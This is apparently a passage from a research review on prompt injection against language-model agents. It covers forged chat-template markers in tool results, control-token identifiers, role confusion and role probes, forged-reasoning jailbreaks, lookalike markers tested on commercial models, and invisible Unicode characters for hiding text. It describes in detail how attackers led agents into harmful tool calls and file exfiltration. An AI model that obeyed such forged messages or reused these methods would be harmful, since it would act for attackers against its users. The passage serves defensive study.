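The Qwen3-8B gap is small enough to depend on the sample, and it ranged from 4.5 to 12.0 points over 16 measurements. However, a run on all 510 direct-harm cases found a gap of 7.1 points that was significant every time. The larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18.0 points. The large gaps on the other families persisted when the sample changed, and those on Llama and Seed-OSS also persisted when the serving software changed. On Llama, putting the extra tokens immediately after the marker reduced the gap, but it stayed above 40 points.

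The researchers also tried two other forged blocks on Qwen3-8B and Llama. The first closes the tool result, adds a fake assistant message reporting that the call succeeded, and opens a user message with the attacker's instruction. Its identity gap was 54.6 points on Llama. On Qwen3-8B, it succeeded in about 94% of cases with or without identifiers, so there was no gap. The second block puts the instruction in a system message, then starts an assistant message in which the assistant agrees to carry it out. Its gaps were 61.5 points on Llama and 18.8 on Qwen3-8B.

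Identifiers also raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo, which counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's goal. Across all four settings, the gap between Matched and Split was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. Llama was tested only in the banking setting, where the gap was 12.4 points (19.1% under Matched and 6.7% under Split). These gaps are smaller than most of those on InjecAgent, partly because the attacks succeeded less often to begin with.

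### One vector at the marker's position

A reserved identifier is only a row number in the table of input vectors, so the effect should come from the vector in that row. Zhan and colleagues tested this by keeping the Reserved sequence intact and replacing only the vector at each marker's position. They tried three replacements: the vector of a different control token, the ordinary-token vector closest to the marker's own, and the average vector of the ordinary tokens that spell the marker. The results table gives direct-harm success over all 510 cases.

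| Vector at each marker position | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own (Reserved) | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| Another control token's | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| The closest ordinary token's | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| Average of the marker's ordinary tokens | 76.9% | 58.4% |
| No replacement, marker split into ordinary tokens | 78.2% | 39.8% |

On both models, a different control token worked about as well as the right one. The substitute was the end-of-text token on Qwen and a token that introduces calls to built-in tools on Llama, neither of which normally opens a user or system message. The models therefore seem to respond much more to something that control-token vectors share than to the exact marker. The researchers tried only one substitute per model, so the result may not hold for every control token.

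On Llama, the vector of the closest ordinary token was enough to restore the whole attack. This weakens any defence that only removes reserved identifiers, because an attacker can type ordinary tokens instead. "Keeping control tokens and content apart" covers attackers who adapt in this way.

On Qwen3-8B, neither ordinary replacement closed the gap between Matched and Split, but the gap was small in this experiment, with Matched only 4.5 points higher. The closest ordinary token on this model is also not very close, with a cosine similarity of only 0.07 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated).

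### Instruction tuning and reasoning

If models learn the meaning of message markers in post-training, the identifiers should have less effect on a base model, which has not been through that stage. Base models do not end their turn, and researchers cannot score their output as tool calls, so Zhan and colleagues used a different measure. They supplied the beginning of a tool call and compared the model's raw scores, or logits, for the first token of the attacker's tool and of the user's tool. The identity gap is the lead of the attacker's tool under Matched minus its lead under Split.

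| Model | Gap in the base version | Gap after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

Odds grow exponentially with the logit gap, so a gap of 0.68 about doubles the odds of the attacker's tool relative to the user's, and a gap of 7.82 multiplies them by about 2,500. Instruction tuning moved all three models towards the reserved identifier, while the effect of the extra tokens hardly changed. This supports the idea that the identifier gets its authority in post-training. However, the logit gap does not predict attack success well. Seed-OSS had the smallest logit gap after tuning but an identity gap of almost 59 points in direct-harm success.

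Reasoning before acting can compensate for missing identifiers. Qwen3-8B normally reasons in writing before it calls a tool, and the researchers reran the same cases with this reasoning switched off. The success rate of direct-harm attacks rose from 83.5% to 85.5% under Matched, which keeps the identifiers, but fell from 74.7% to 35.7% under Split, which lacks them. The identity gap therefore widened from 8.8 to 49.8 points. Most of the attacks that no longer succeeded ended without a tool call. Data-stealing attacks, which had shown no gap on Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, now showed a gap of 26.2 points.

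The most likely explanation is that a real identifier signals a new message immediately, while a model that sees only the text has to infer that one has begun. The larger Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern, and its gap grew from 17.6 to 34.7 points. On GLM-4.5, success without identifiers also fell sharply, but it was already so low that the gap changed by only two to four points.

Reasoning can make a model less safe. On Qwen3-8B, it more than doubled the success of forged markers that had lost their identifiers.

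### Why an earlier test found no effect

Seven months earlier, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*. Splitting the markers into single characters lowered the probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Replacing the markers' angle brackets with their HTML codes lowered it to 46.29%, and removing the brackets lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack needs text that looks like a tag, but not the special tokens themselves.

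Zhan and colleagues applied the same character-by-character split to their own cases. When Qwen3-8B generated a full response, the split lowered direct-harm success by 54 points. They then supplied the beginning of a tool call and measured the probability that the model would name the attacker's tool.

| Model | Probability with identifiers | Probability with markers split into characters |
|---|---|---|
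| Qwen3-8B | 99.998% | 99.860% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.52% | 55.72% |

The Qwen3-8B figures closely reproduce the earlier result. The probability started above 99% in every case, so it barely changed even when the odds fell from about 50,000 to 1 to about 700 to 1. Supplying the beginning of a tool call also hides attacks that fail because the model does not call any tool.

Case selection does not explain the null result. Deng and colleagues kept only cases where the template attack worked and a plainly worded injection failed. When the newer study applied that rule to its own Qwen3-8B data, the identity gap rose from 8.1 to 12.8 points.

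The reproduction is not exact, because Deng and colleagues describe their measure as the probability of the token that opens a tool call, and they used an attack template optimised by automated search. Even so, their result cannot show that identifiers are irrelevant. Their finding about brackets is better supported, since both studies found that the markers' text strongly affects Qwen3-8B.

### Appearance and identifier in a simpler task

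Yang and colleagues measured both properties in a setting without agents. They gave five models 296 short tasks, such as classifying a sentence's sentiment or answering a question from a passage. The attacker's text came at the end of the user message and asked the model to reply with a fixed code. In the main attack, this text closed the user message, added a one-word assistant reply, and opened a new user message containing the request.

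With a system message that only described the task, average success was 62.4% without markers, 92.8% with the markers as ordinary tokens, and 99.9% with reserved identifiers. The markers' appearance added 30.4 percentage points, and their identifiers added another 7.1. Lookalike markers with altered spellings reached 93.0%, so almost any text shaped like a boundary was enough on these models. This fits the argument in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) that models infer who wrote a passage mainly from how it sounds.

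The researchers then added an instruction to the system message telling the model to treat the user message as data and ignore any instructions inside it. The table shows how many percentage points appearance and identifiers added to the success rate under each system message. The figures for the system message with the added instruction are differences between the study's published success rates.

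| Model | Appearance, task only | Identifier, task only | Appearance, with "treat as data" | Identifier, with "treat as data" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 41.2 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 64.2 | 32.8 | 23.3 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.1 | 2.0 | −24.0 | 4.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −1.7 |
| Average | 30.4 | 7.1 | 9.7 | 26.5 |

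The added instruction reversed the averages, but its effect differed greatly between models. On Ministral, it stopped every injection without markers, but a forged user message still succeeded 99.0% of the time with identifiers and 23.3% of the time without them. Nearly all injections failed on Gemma, while almost all succeeded on gpt-oss-20b with or without the instruction.

Even with the task-only system message, the average gain of 7.1 points is misleading because nearly all of it comes from Ministral. The gain also depends on the attacker's wording. When the attacker asked for a verification code instead of telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, the identifiers lowered average success by 1.2 points, and Ministral's 32.8-point gain disappeared.

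Identifiers mattered more when the attacker forged a tool result. Across the two of the five models whose templates have a tool role, the attack succeeded 33.1% of the time with identifiers and 7.4% without. It hardly ever worked on one of them, Ministral, so the evidence comes almost entirely from the other, Qwen3.8-27B, where removing identifiers lowered the success rate from 66.2% to 14.5%. With the "treat as data" instruction, removing them lowered Qwen3.8-27B's rate from 53.4% to 0.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model has no basis for treating text as a tool result unless control tokens mark it as one.

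Zhan and colleagues also tested forged tool results on four models, using only tool-protocol markers that `split_special_tokens` misses. They found identity gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points. These attacks had success rates 18 to 51 points lower than forged system messages did.

### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between models cannot be the whole explanation, because both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B and got very different results.

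| Study and forged message | Attacker's goal | With identifiers | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues: system message in a tool result | Harmful tool call | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 |
| Zhan and colleagues: assistant reply and user message in a tool result | Harmful tool call | 100.0% | 45.4% | 54.6 |
| Yang and colleagues: assistant reply and user message in a user message | Print a code | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.3 |
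| Yang and colleagues: the same, with "treat as data" | Print a code | 98.3% | 50.0% | 48.3 |
| Yang and colleagues: system message in a user message | Print a code | 25.7% | 90.9% | −65.2 |

The order of the forged messages does not explain the difference either. The second and third rows both use a fake assistant reply followed by a fake user message, yet the identifiers added 54.6 points in one and 0.3 in the other.

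The third and fourth rows, which differ only in the system message, suggest that identifiers add most when the text alone often fails. Under the task-only system message, text that looked like a boundary already succeeded 92.8% of the time on average. That left 7.2 points to gain, and the identifiers added 7.1 of them. The same limit affected the earlier null result on Qwen3-8B. A harmful tool call is probably also harder to elicit than a printed code, so the agent tests had more room to show what the identifiers add.

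This limit does not explain all the results. With the verification-code request, the marker text succeeded on Ministral only 67.6% of the time, and identifiers still added nothing. Yang and colleagues also tested another instruction-tuned model, which other researchers had released as a baseline for comparing training methods. On that model, a forged user message succeeded 61.1% of the time with identifiers and 60.8% without them.

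Where the attacker's text appears may also matter. Forging a user message inside a user message gives the text no extra authority, whereas a forged boundary in a tool result can give authority to text that normally has none. A small demonstration by Yang and colleagues is consistent with this. When 24 retrieved documents each contained a forged system message, the attack on Qwen3.8-27B worked with all 24 if the markers had identifiers and with only one if they did not. But neither study moved the same attack between a user message and a tool result, so nobody has tested this explanation directly.

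The results for forged system messages in user text remain the hardest to explain. Averaged over the five models, these forgeries succeeded 46.9% of the time with identifiers and 68.0% without them. The identifiers made the attack weaker on Gemma, Llama and Ministral but stronger on Qwen3.8-27B. The effect on Llama is the opposite of that in agent tests, where the same kind of forgery depended heavily on identifiers. The two experiments differ in the attacker's goal, the place of the forged text and the rest of the prompt, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

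The evidence has other gaps. Only the agent study controlled for the number of tokens, though that control made little difference. That study did not test a system message telling the model to distrust tool results, the condition that mattered most in the other study. The vector replacements cover only two models, and the comparison of base and instruction-tuned versions leaves out Llama and GLM, two of the families with the largest identity gaps.

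None of these comparisons includes commercial models, because customers cannot choose which identifiers those models receive. Edelman and colleagues found that forged boundaries work on several commercial models without real control tokens, but it is unknown how much more an attacker would gain from the identifiers.

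## How models judge who wrote a passage

Forged markers without real identifiers still led Qwen3-8B to call the attacker's tool in about three quarters of the direct-harm cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in about two fifths. Every label in those prompts was correct, since the template marked the outside text as a tool result and no control token inside it indicated another source. The models had enough information to attribute the text correctly, yet they acted on it as if it had more authority than a tool result. Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for cases where a model treats text as if it came from a role other than the one it is labelled with.

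### One reliable rule and two unreliable ones

Edelman and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can follow the reliable rule, reading the role word after the last genuine boundary, without error in conversations up to a fixed length. The same network, with different weights, can follow rules that fail under attack. In simplified form, the network gives the latest message a score

z = (1 − w) · C + w · r

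and attributes the message to the user if z is positive and to a tool if z is negative.

C measures content. For each token, the network takes the logarithm of the ratio of the token's frequency in user messages to its frequency in tool messages, then averages the results over neighbouring tokens. r measures structure, and is +1 if the role word after the latest boundary is "user" and −1 if it is "tool". The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between content and structure. The weight η sets how much a lookalike marker counts as a boundary when the network searches for the role word, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

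The table shows how three settings perform when a tool result imitates a user's content, a message boundary, or both.

| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Imitated content | Lookalike boundary | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only (w = 0) | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Latest boundary, real or lookalike (w = 1, η = 1) | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Latest genuine boundary (w = 1, η = 0) | Right | Right | Right | Right |

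The entries for the content rule hold only with high probability, because a short message may happen to contain untypical words.

All three rules work on ordinary conversations, where web pages are written in their usual style and rarely contain anything that looks like a message boundary. Training changes a weight only if the change improves the model's predictions. When the training data contain no lookalike markers, η has no effect on those predictions, so training doesn't teach the model to ignore such markers. The proof covers only what such a network can do, and commercial models may have learned other rules.

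### Shortcuts in role learning

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a model relying on unreliable cues. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, to treat system text as instructions and user text as data. Each of their about 2,300 training examples paired a task with a user message that could be read as either data or a new request. The examples contained no attacks, so the model could not do well in tests by memorising attack phrases.

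The training raised the model's resistance to one set of attempts to extract the system prompt from 10% to 90%, but it didn't teach the model to rely on roles. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples, a model that relied on roles would have switched tasks, but the replies hardly changed. The model had learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions in any role. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance to one set of hijacking attempts from 33% to 72%.

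Position also affected the model's judgments. When Wang and colleagues put harmless general sentences before the main instruction in the system message, accuracy on one attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Empty filler tokens also weakened the instruction, as did changing only the position numbers that the model receives with its tokens. The model seemed to treat the text nearest the beginning as privileged and to rank all later text equally.

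Wang and colleagues could reduce each shortcut with more training data, but they expect others to appear. They think the usual prompt format signals each token's role to the model too weakly.

Training against attacks can make a model less sensitive to roles. The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. In their tests, the system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and a sentence lifting this restriction was inserted into either the user message or the system message. The model should ignore the sentence in the user message and obey it in the system message. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 refused 100% of requests when the sentence was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system message. Afterwards, it refused 99.8% and 99.2%. It had apparently learned to refuse whenever it saw such a sentence, in either message.

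However, models do not always follow the earlier of two conflicting instructions. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and varied only how the instructions were delivered. When two instructions shared a message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When instructions from users, tools and saved notes arrived in separate messages, Qwen 3 models followed the later one in 69% to 89% of such replies, while gpt-oss models followed the earlier and later ones about equally often. Attackers and developers therefore cannot count on one position working for every model and message layout.

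### Role probes

A model that obeys instructions in a web page may have mistaken them for the user's, or it may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two, so Ye and colleagues built role probes, which use a model's activations at each token to estimate which role the model assigns to that token.

A probe of this kind is a simple classifier. If it were trained on normal conversations, where style matches the role labels, it might learn to recognise style. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the markers for five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were identical in all five versions, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They also left the marker tokens themselves out of the training data.

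They first applied the probes to a gardening conversation with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The table gives the average probability the probe assigned to the reasoning role across the model's reasoning text.

| Version of the conversation | Probability of the reasoning role |
|---|---|
| Correct markers | 85% |
| All markers removed | 83% |
| Everything inside one user message | 85% |

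In the last version, the probe gave the user role a probability of only 2% for the same text, even though the user label was the only one present.

Ye and colleagues then put user-written text from 200 real conversations inside tool markers, as happens when a web page contains a command. They tested gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. With correct markers, the probability of the user role averaged 84% to 100%, depending on the model. Inside tool markers, it still averaged 76% to 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. Changing the markers had even less effect on text in the assistant's style.

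They conclude that these models represent "labelled as user" and "sounds like a user" in much the same way, and that style dominates when the two conflict. They add in a footnote that the two signals may overlap along the direction a probe reads without being identical. A probe trained on web text might also respond to something else that reasoning markers and a reasoning style share, such as which words are likely to come next. The probe results therefore need support from behavioural evidence, and the attack experiments provide some.

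For the system role, position had the effect that style had elsewhere. Ye and colleagues removed all markers from conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly marked system message 100 tokens in. On gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave that message only a 5% probability of being system text, but gave unmarked text at the beginning a probability approaching 100%. This matches the position shortcut in Llama, though gpt-oss-20b had probably almost never encountered a system message anywhere but at the start.

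Labels can still affect a model's internal state when nothing contradicts them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, gave 25 open-weight models the same message under an assistant, user or system label. In 13 of the models, the assistant version was internally distinct from the other two. Seven of those 13 also identified the assistant version as their own. When asked who wrote the message, Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, answered "you" with a probability of 77% for the assistant version and at most 7% for the others.

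Li and colleagues also changed the internal values that carried this difference in six models, including gpt-oss-20b, the main subject of the role-probe experiments. When they gave an assistant message the values from the user version, the models almost stopped identifying it as their own. The label therefore reaches gpt-oss-20b's internal state and influences its answers, at least when the style doesn't suggest a different author. But 12 of the 25 models showed no distinct mark for their own messages, and the study did not include tool labels, which matter most for indirect injection.

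### Does role confusion predict successful attacks?

To test the link to attacks, Ye and colleagues added text that imitates a model's private reasoning to harmful requests and sent both in a user message. The models were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three versions of GPT-5, all from 2025. They refused nearly all of the harmful requests alone, but the attack succeeded about 60% of the time with the forged reasoning added. Obviously irrelevant justifications in that reasoning worked about as well as plausible ones, so the strength of the argument does not seem to explain the result.

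The researchers then had another model rewrite the forged reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the target's characteristic style. Average success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the average probability of the reasoning role also fell, from 79% for the forged text to 29% for the rewritten version. The forged text scored higher than the model's genuine reasoning, which averaged 68%.

This is strong evidence that style can cause an attack to succeed on these models. The researchers also report that success rose from 9% among the attempts with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% among those with the highest. These figures add less evidence than they seem to because they pool the original and rewritten forgeries, so they partly repeat the same comparison.

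In a separate experiment on ordinary prompt injection, Ye and colleagues had an agent running gpt-oss-20b summarise a web page that contained a command to send a secret file to an outside server. They placed the command in 212 frames. Some stated in plain words that the user had written the next passage, others imitated chat markers, and 30 gave no indication of a role. The researchers measured the probability of the user role only over the tokens of the command, which were the same in every frame.

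In 1,000 trials, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. Frames that named the user made up 24% of all frames but 100% of those in the top 5% by user score. The score also predicted success among frames that named the same role. In the study's regression, a ten-percentage-point increase in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

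The command's style was constant in this experiment, so the frames, not differences in style, explain the result. The five frames with the highest user scores all imitated chat markers or labels. The data therefore support a broader claim than "style overrides tags": gpt-oss-20b also responds to structure that an attacker can write in ordinary text. The trials used one model, one command and ten web pages, and the model may comply because of some other change that accompanies the rise in user scores.

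*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), an outside test, adapted the method to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and found a similar but weaker pattern. It measured how strongly injected text registered as system text, whereas the original agent trials measured how strongly it registered as user text. The table shows how often a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance.

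| Model | Successful attacks | Unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.802 | 0.757 |

Successful attacks looked more like system text on both models, though the difference on Gemma was small. A measure based on how far the model's attention moves away from the user's task was better at separating successful attacks from harmless prompts (0.949 and 0.887). Role confusion is one internal sign of a successful attack, though not the most informative one on these models.

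### Lookalike markers on closed models

The probe experiments need access to a model's internal values, which companies do not provide for their commercial models. In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues tested commercial models through their behaviour instead. In AgentDojo's simulated office, they put lookalike markers in tool results to make part of the result look like a new message from the user. The researchers say the markers reached the models as ordinary tokens.

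A model may ignore an injected request because it recognises the source, or because it would not carry out the request for anyone. To separate these explanations, Edelman and colleagues also had the real user make the attacker's request after the original task was finished. They then divided the success rate of the injections by that of the user's requests. A ratio of 100% means the injected request worked as often as the user's.

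| Model, from highest ratio to lowest | Injection-to-control ratio | Success when injected | Success when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

The ratio compares how often a model carried out injected tasks with how often it carried out the same tasks for the user, so it is not an attack success rate. Claude Opus 5 has the highest ratio, 103.6%, but carried out fewer than a third of the tasks in either case. Its ratio is within the margin of error of 100%, and the researchers doubt that the model really prefers injected requests. For four of the six models, the forgery worked about as well as a real user request. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet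 5 resisted about a third of the injected requests they would have fulfilled for the user.

These results depend on a permissive threat model in which the attacker could put any text in a tool result and the software did not escape it. Escaping means rewriting characters such as quotation marks and line breaks so that they cannot be mistaken for structure. By default, AgentDojo escapes tool output by converting it to YAML, a text format for structured data.

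Edelman and colleagues repeated the test under stricter conditions on two models. On GPT-5.4, the ratio was 86.6% with YAML and 82.6% with JSON. On Claude Opus 5, the attack did not succeed with YAML, but the ratio was 83.6% with JSON. Formatting a tool's output can therefore stop a forgery, but whether it does depends on the model and the format.

The researchers also built a simpler test in which the user's task and the attacker's came from the same pool of everyday requests, such as adding a meeting to a calendar. The injected request succeeded every time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and more than 98% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It succeeded only 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had shown almost no resistance in AgentDojo, so one benchmark is not enough to establish that a model is resistant.

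Claude Opus 5 dates from July 2026, so the weakness persisted in some of that year's commercial models. Nobody has published the same test on the models the three companies released later that year. Both experiments combined lookalike markers with convincing content, so they do not show how much the markers contributed.

### Asking models who said what

To separate content from structure, Edelman and colleagues stopped asking models to act and instead asked them who had written a passage. They gave a model a finished conversation, quoted a few words from it and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result, allowing only yes or no as an answer.

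To test misleading content, they merged several consecutive messages from a real agent conversation into one. A passage in the middle then read like one role's writing but was in another role's message, with no fake markers around it. To test misleading structure, they filled the messages with random web text, so the wording didn't indicate who wrote it, and added lookalike markers and role words. They tried several styles of marker on each model and reported the most effective, so the structure results are a worst case.

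Models failed in different ways. Fake structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than fake structure did, and both fooled Qwen3.5-27B every time. Few models seemed to use the reliable rule. But the results changed with the exact wording of the question, and Edelman and colleagues do not claim that any model always uses the same mixture of cues.

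A model's answer about who wrote a passage might not match the judgement it acts on. Edelman and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B and found that the two matched. The models misattributed a passage when the injection in it had fooled them, and attributed it correctly when it had not. An attacker can make the answer differ from the judgement by adding an instruction about how to answer such questions.

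### Why training against one cue can leave the other

To see how a model might come to rely on one cue, Edelman and colleagues trained tiny two-layer models on artificial conversations, with random tokens in place of words. Users and tools drew their tokens from different distributions, so each role had a recognisable "style". Training had three stages:

1. The models learned to predict text that mostly had no boundaries. In 10% of the conversations, ordinary tokens marked the start and end of each message.
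2. They learned conversations with real control tokens, in which content and labels always agreed.
3. They practised on messages whose content imitated another role, with the correct response as the target.

After the second stage, the models handled ordinary conversations almost perfectly and resisted fake boundaries, but they failed on imitated content. After the third stage, they resisted imitated content but failed on fake boundaries, and an attack that combined the two still worked nearly as well as before. Their attention had moved from the content of a message to the role word at its start, and they treated that word the same way whether the boundary before it was real or fake.

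The weight η explains how this can happen. The second and third stages never included fake boundaries, so a model that treated them as real and one that ignored them would make the same predictions on all of the data in those stages. The first stage had already taught the models that ordinary tokens can mark a message, and the later stages provided no training signal to undo this.

Edelman and colleagues got a similar result with a full-sized model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B twice on the authorship question, once against misleading content and once against lookalike markers. The table shows how often each version answered correctly on types of injection it had not seen in training.

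| Test | Before fine-tuning | Trained against misleading content | Trained against lookalike markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Lookalikes of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other lookalike markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each kind of training generalised well to new examples of the same cue, but barely or not at all to the other cue. This could explain why commercial models that resist many plainly worded injections still accept a forged user message. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the companies do not publish their training data. The fine-tuning result is about how models answer questions about authorship, and the researchers do not report whether the fine-tuned models became safer as agents.

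### Where the accounts disagree

Ye and colleagues argue that style and other cues that an attacker can write override a passage's label. Edelman and colleagues report that models use a mixture of content and structure, which varies between models. Zhan and colleagues kept the text fixed, changed only its encoding, and found that a real token identifier can account for much of a forged message's authority. These findings partly conflict, though some of the disagreement comes from differences in the models and measures used.

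None of the three groups disputes that labels affect the model's internal state. Role probes could not work on neutral text if labels left no trace there, and Li and colleagues changed what a model claimed to have written by editing that trace. The groups disagree about how much a label influences the model's judgment compared with other evidence.

In all four models that Ye and colleagues probed, style outweighed the label when the two conflicted. This does not hold for every model, because misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash when the researchers asked it about authorship. The two findings conflict only if both describe language models in general. The first comes from internal values and the second from a model's answer to a question, and the same model could give different results on the two measures.

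Genuine roles also influence behaviour in the gpt-oss models, where the probes found style so dominant. When Laddha and colleagues put a developer's instruction after a conflicting one, the models followed it in about 88% of the conflicts they resolved. When the same instruction appeared in a user message with a written label naming its source, they followed it in 54% to 63%. These instructions were short and plain, without a strong style, so style could still outweigh role where it is distinctive.

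Ye and colleagues state without qualification that sounding like a role is as good as being labelled with it, which is too strong as a general claim. If it were true of every model, the same forged message would work equally well with and without real identifiers, but it did not on Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. Ye and colleagues did not probe any of these three models, so their measurements may be right for the models they studied.

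The results for Qwen3-8B fit the mixed account better than one based on style, even though identifiers added little while the model was reasoning. Capitalising one letter in each marker, without changing the attacker's request or its style, sharply weakened the attack. The model was therefore relying on the appearance of a boundary.

The experiments also concern different labels. Ye and colleagues tested whether the genuine label around a message protects against text inside it, while Zhan and colleagues tested whether a forged boundary inside a message becomes stronger when it uses a real control token. Both results could be true of the same model, because it could give little weight to the tool label hundreds of tokens earlier and a great deal to a new control token just before the attacker's request.

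**Lookalike markers are enough.** Zhan and colleagues found the attack less effective without real control tokens. Edelman and colleagues contrast this with their own results and say that the attack still works on modern models when "implemented correctly". The findings are compatible, because a forgery can succeed without real control tokens and still work better with them. The two groups also used different forged messages and different measures, and a ratio of 90% can correspond to a success rate of 45%.

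Ye and colleagues argue that the failure comes from models misjudging who wrote the text, not from disobedience. The control in Edelman and colleagues' experiment fits this, because four closed models treated the forgery almost exactly as they treated the user. The evidence is weaker for conflicts between system and user instructions. In 160 such conflicts on gpt-oss-20b, the balance between system and user scores predicted which instruction the model would follow better than chance, but with many errors (0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

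*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of conflict in Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system message only 10% of the time. A probe of the model's internal state just before it answered predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prediction from the type and wording of the conflict. Strengthening a related internal signal raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%. Because the probe predicts which instruction the model will follow rather than who the model thinks wrote it, the experiment cannot show whether the model misjudged the source or disregarded it.

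The second version of *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) withdraws the first version's interpretation that models recognised fabricated authority and obeyed it anyway. The first version reported that models detected the fabrication in 98.7% of trials and carried out the request in 99.3%. But the automatic check for detection had mostly matched negated phrases, and when two judges read 150 repeated responses, they never agreed that a model had recognised the claimed authority as fabricated.

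## Invisible characters in model input

An invisible character is a Unicode character that software receives but normal displays do not draw, so text can reach a model without appearing on the screen. The Unicode standard gives each character of the world's writing systems a number called a code point, such as U+0041 for the letter A.

Invisible characters and control tokens can both mislead a model. A control token is part of one model's vocabulary, marks structure, and has a visible written form. Invisible characters are Unicode characters that the tokenizer turns into ordinary tokens, as it does with letters and commas, so they cannot start a message or change a role. An encoder that meets the safety condition for control tokens therefore lets invisible characters through, and a filter that deletes invisible characters does not stop a forged message boundary.

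### The main kinds

| Kind | Ordinary use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | Flags of England, Scotland and Wales | Spell out hidden text, one character per letter |
| Zero-width characters | Joining emojis; shaping letters in Indic scripts | Split words, or encode hidden text in binary |
| Variation selectors | Choosing the plain or the colourful form of a symbol | Encode hidden data, one selector per byte |
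| Direction controls | Mixing right-to-left and left-to-right text | Change the order in which text appears |
| Older control characters, such as backspace | Terminals and source code | Disrupted some 2023 models in long runs |

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of the 235 code points in Unicode's control and format categories had no visible effect when displayed in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet, though other programs might draw some of them. The count excludes the 256 variation selectors, which belong to another category.

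An attacker can encode any text with only two of these characters. In Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger uses one invisible character for 0 and another for 1. The encoded text is long, but a filter that blocks only the best-known invisible characters will miss it. In April 2026, MITRE added an entry for invisible Unicode to its widely used catalogue of attack techniques. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026) cites GlassWorm, malware that hid its code in private-use Unicode characters that most programs show as blank.

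Older control characters also affect models, but their effect seems to have little to do with being invisible. *Don't you (forget NLP)* (Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues at Dropbox, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 answered two questions separated by one carriage return, the character that moves a terminal's cursor back to the start of the line. With 350 carriage returns between the questions, it ignored the first, as if the second had overwritten it.

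Backspaces do not fit that explanation. Up to 4,000 real backspace characters changed nothing, but 450 copies of `\b`, the visible code that programmers type for a backspace, made the model drop the first question. In another test, the prompt told GPT-3.5 to answer only from a supplied text. When 587 copies of `\b` came before the question, the model named a film that the text did not mention. Long repetition is the likelier cause. GPT-4 was already resistant to it in prompts of up to about 8,000 tokens.

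### What a reviewer sees and what a model receives

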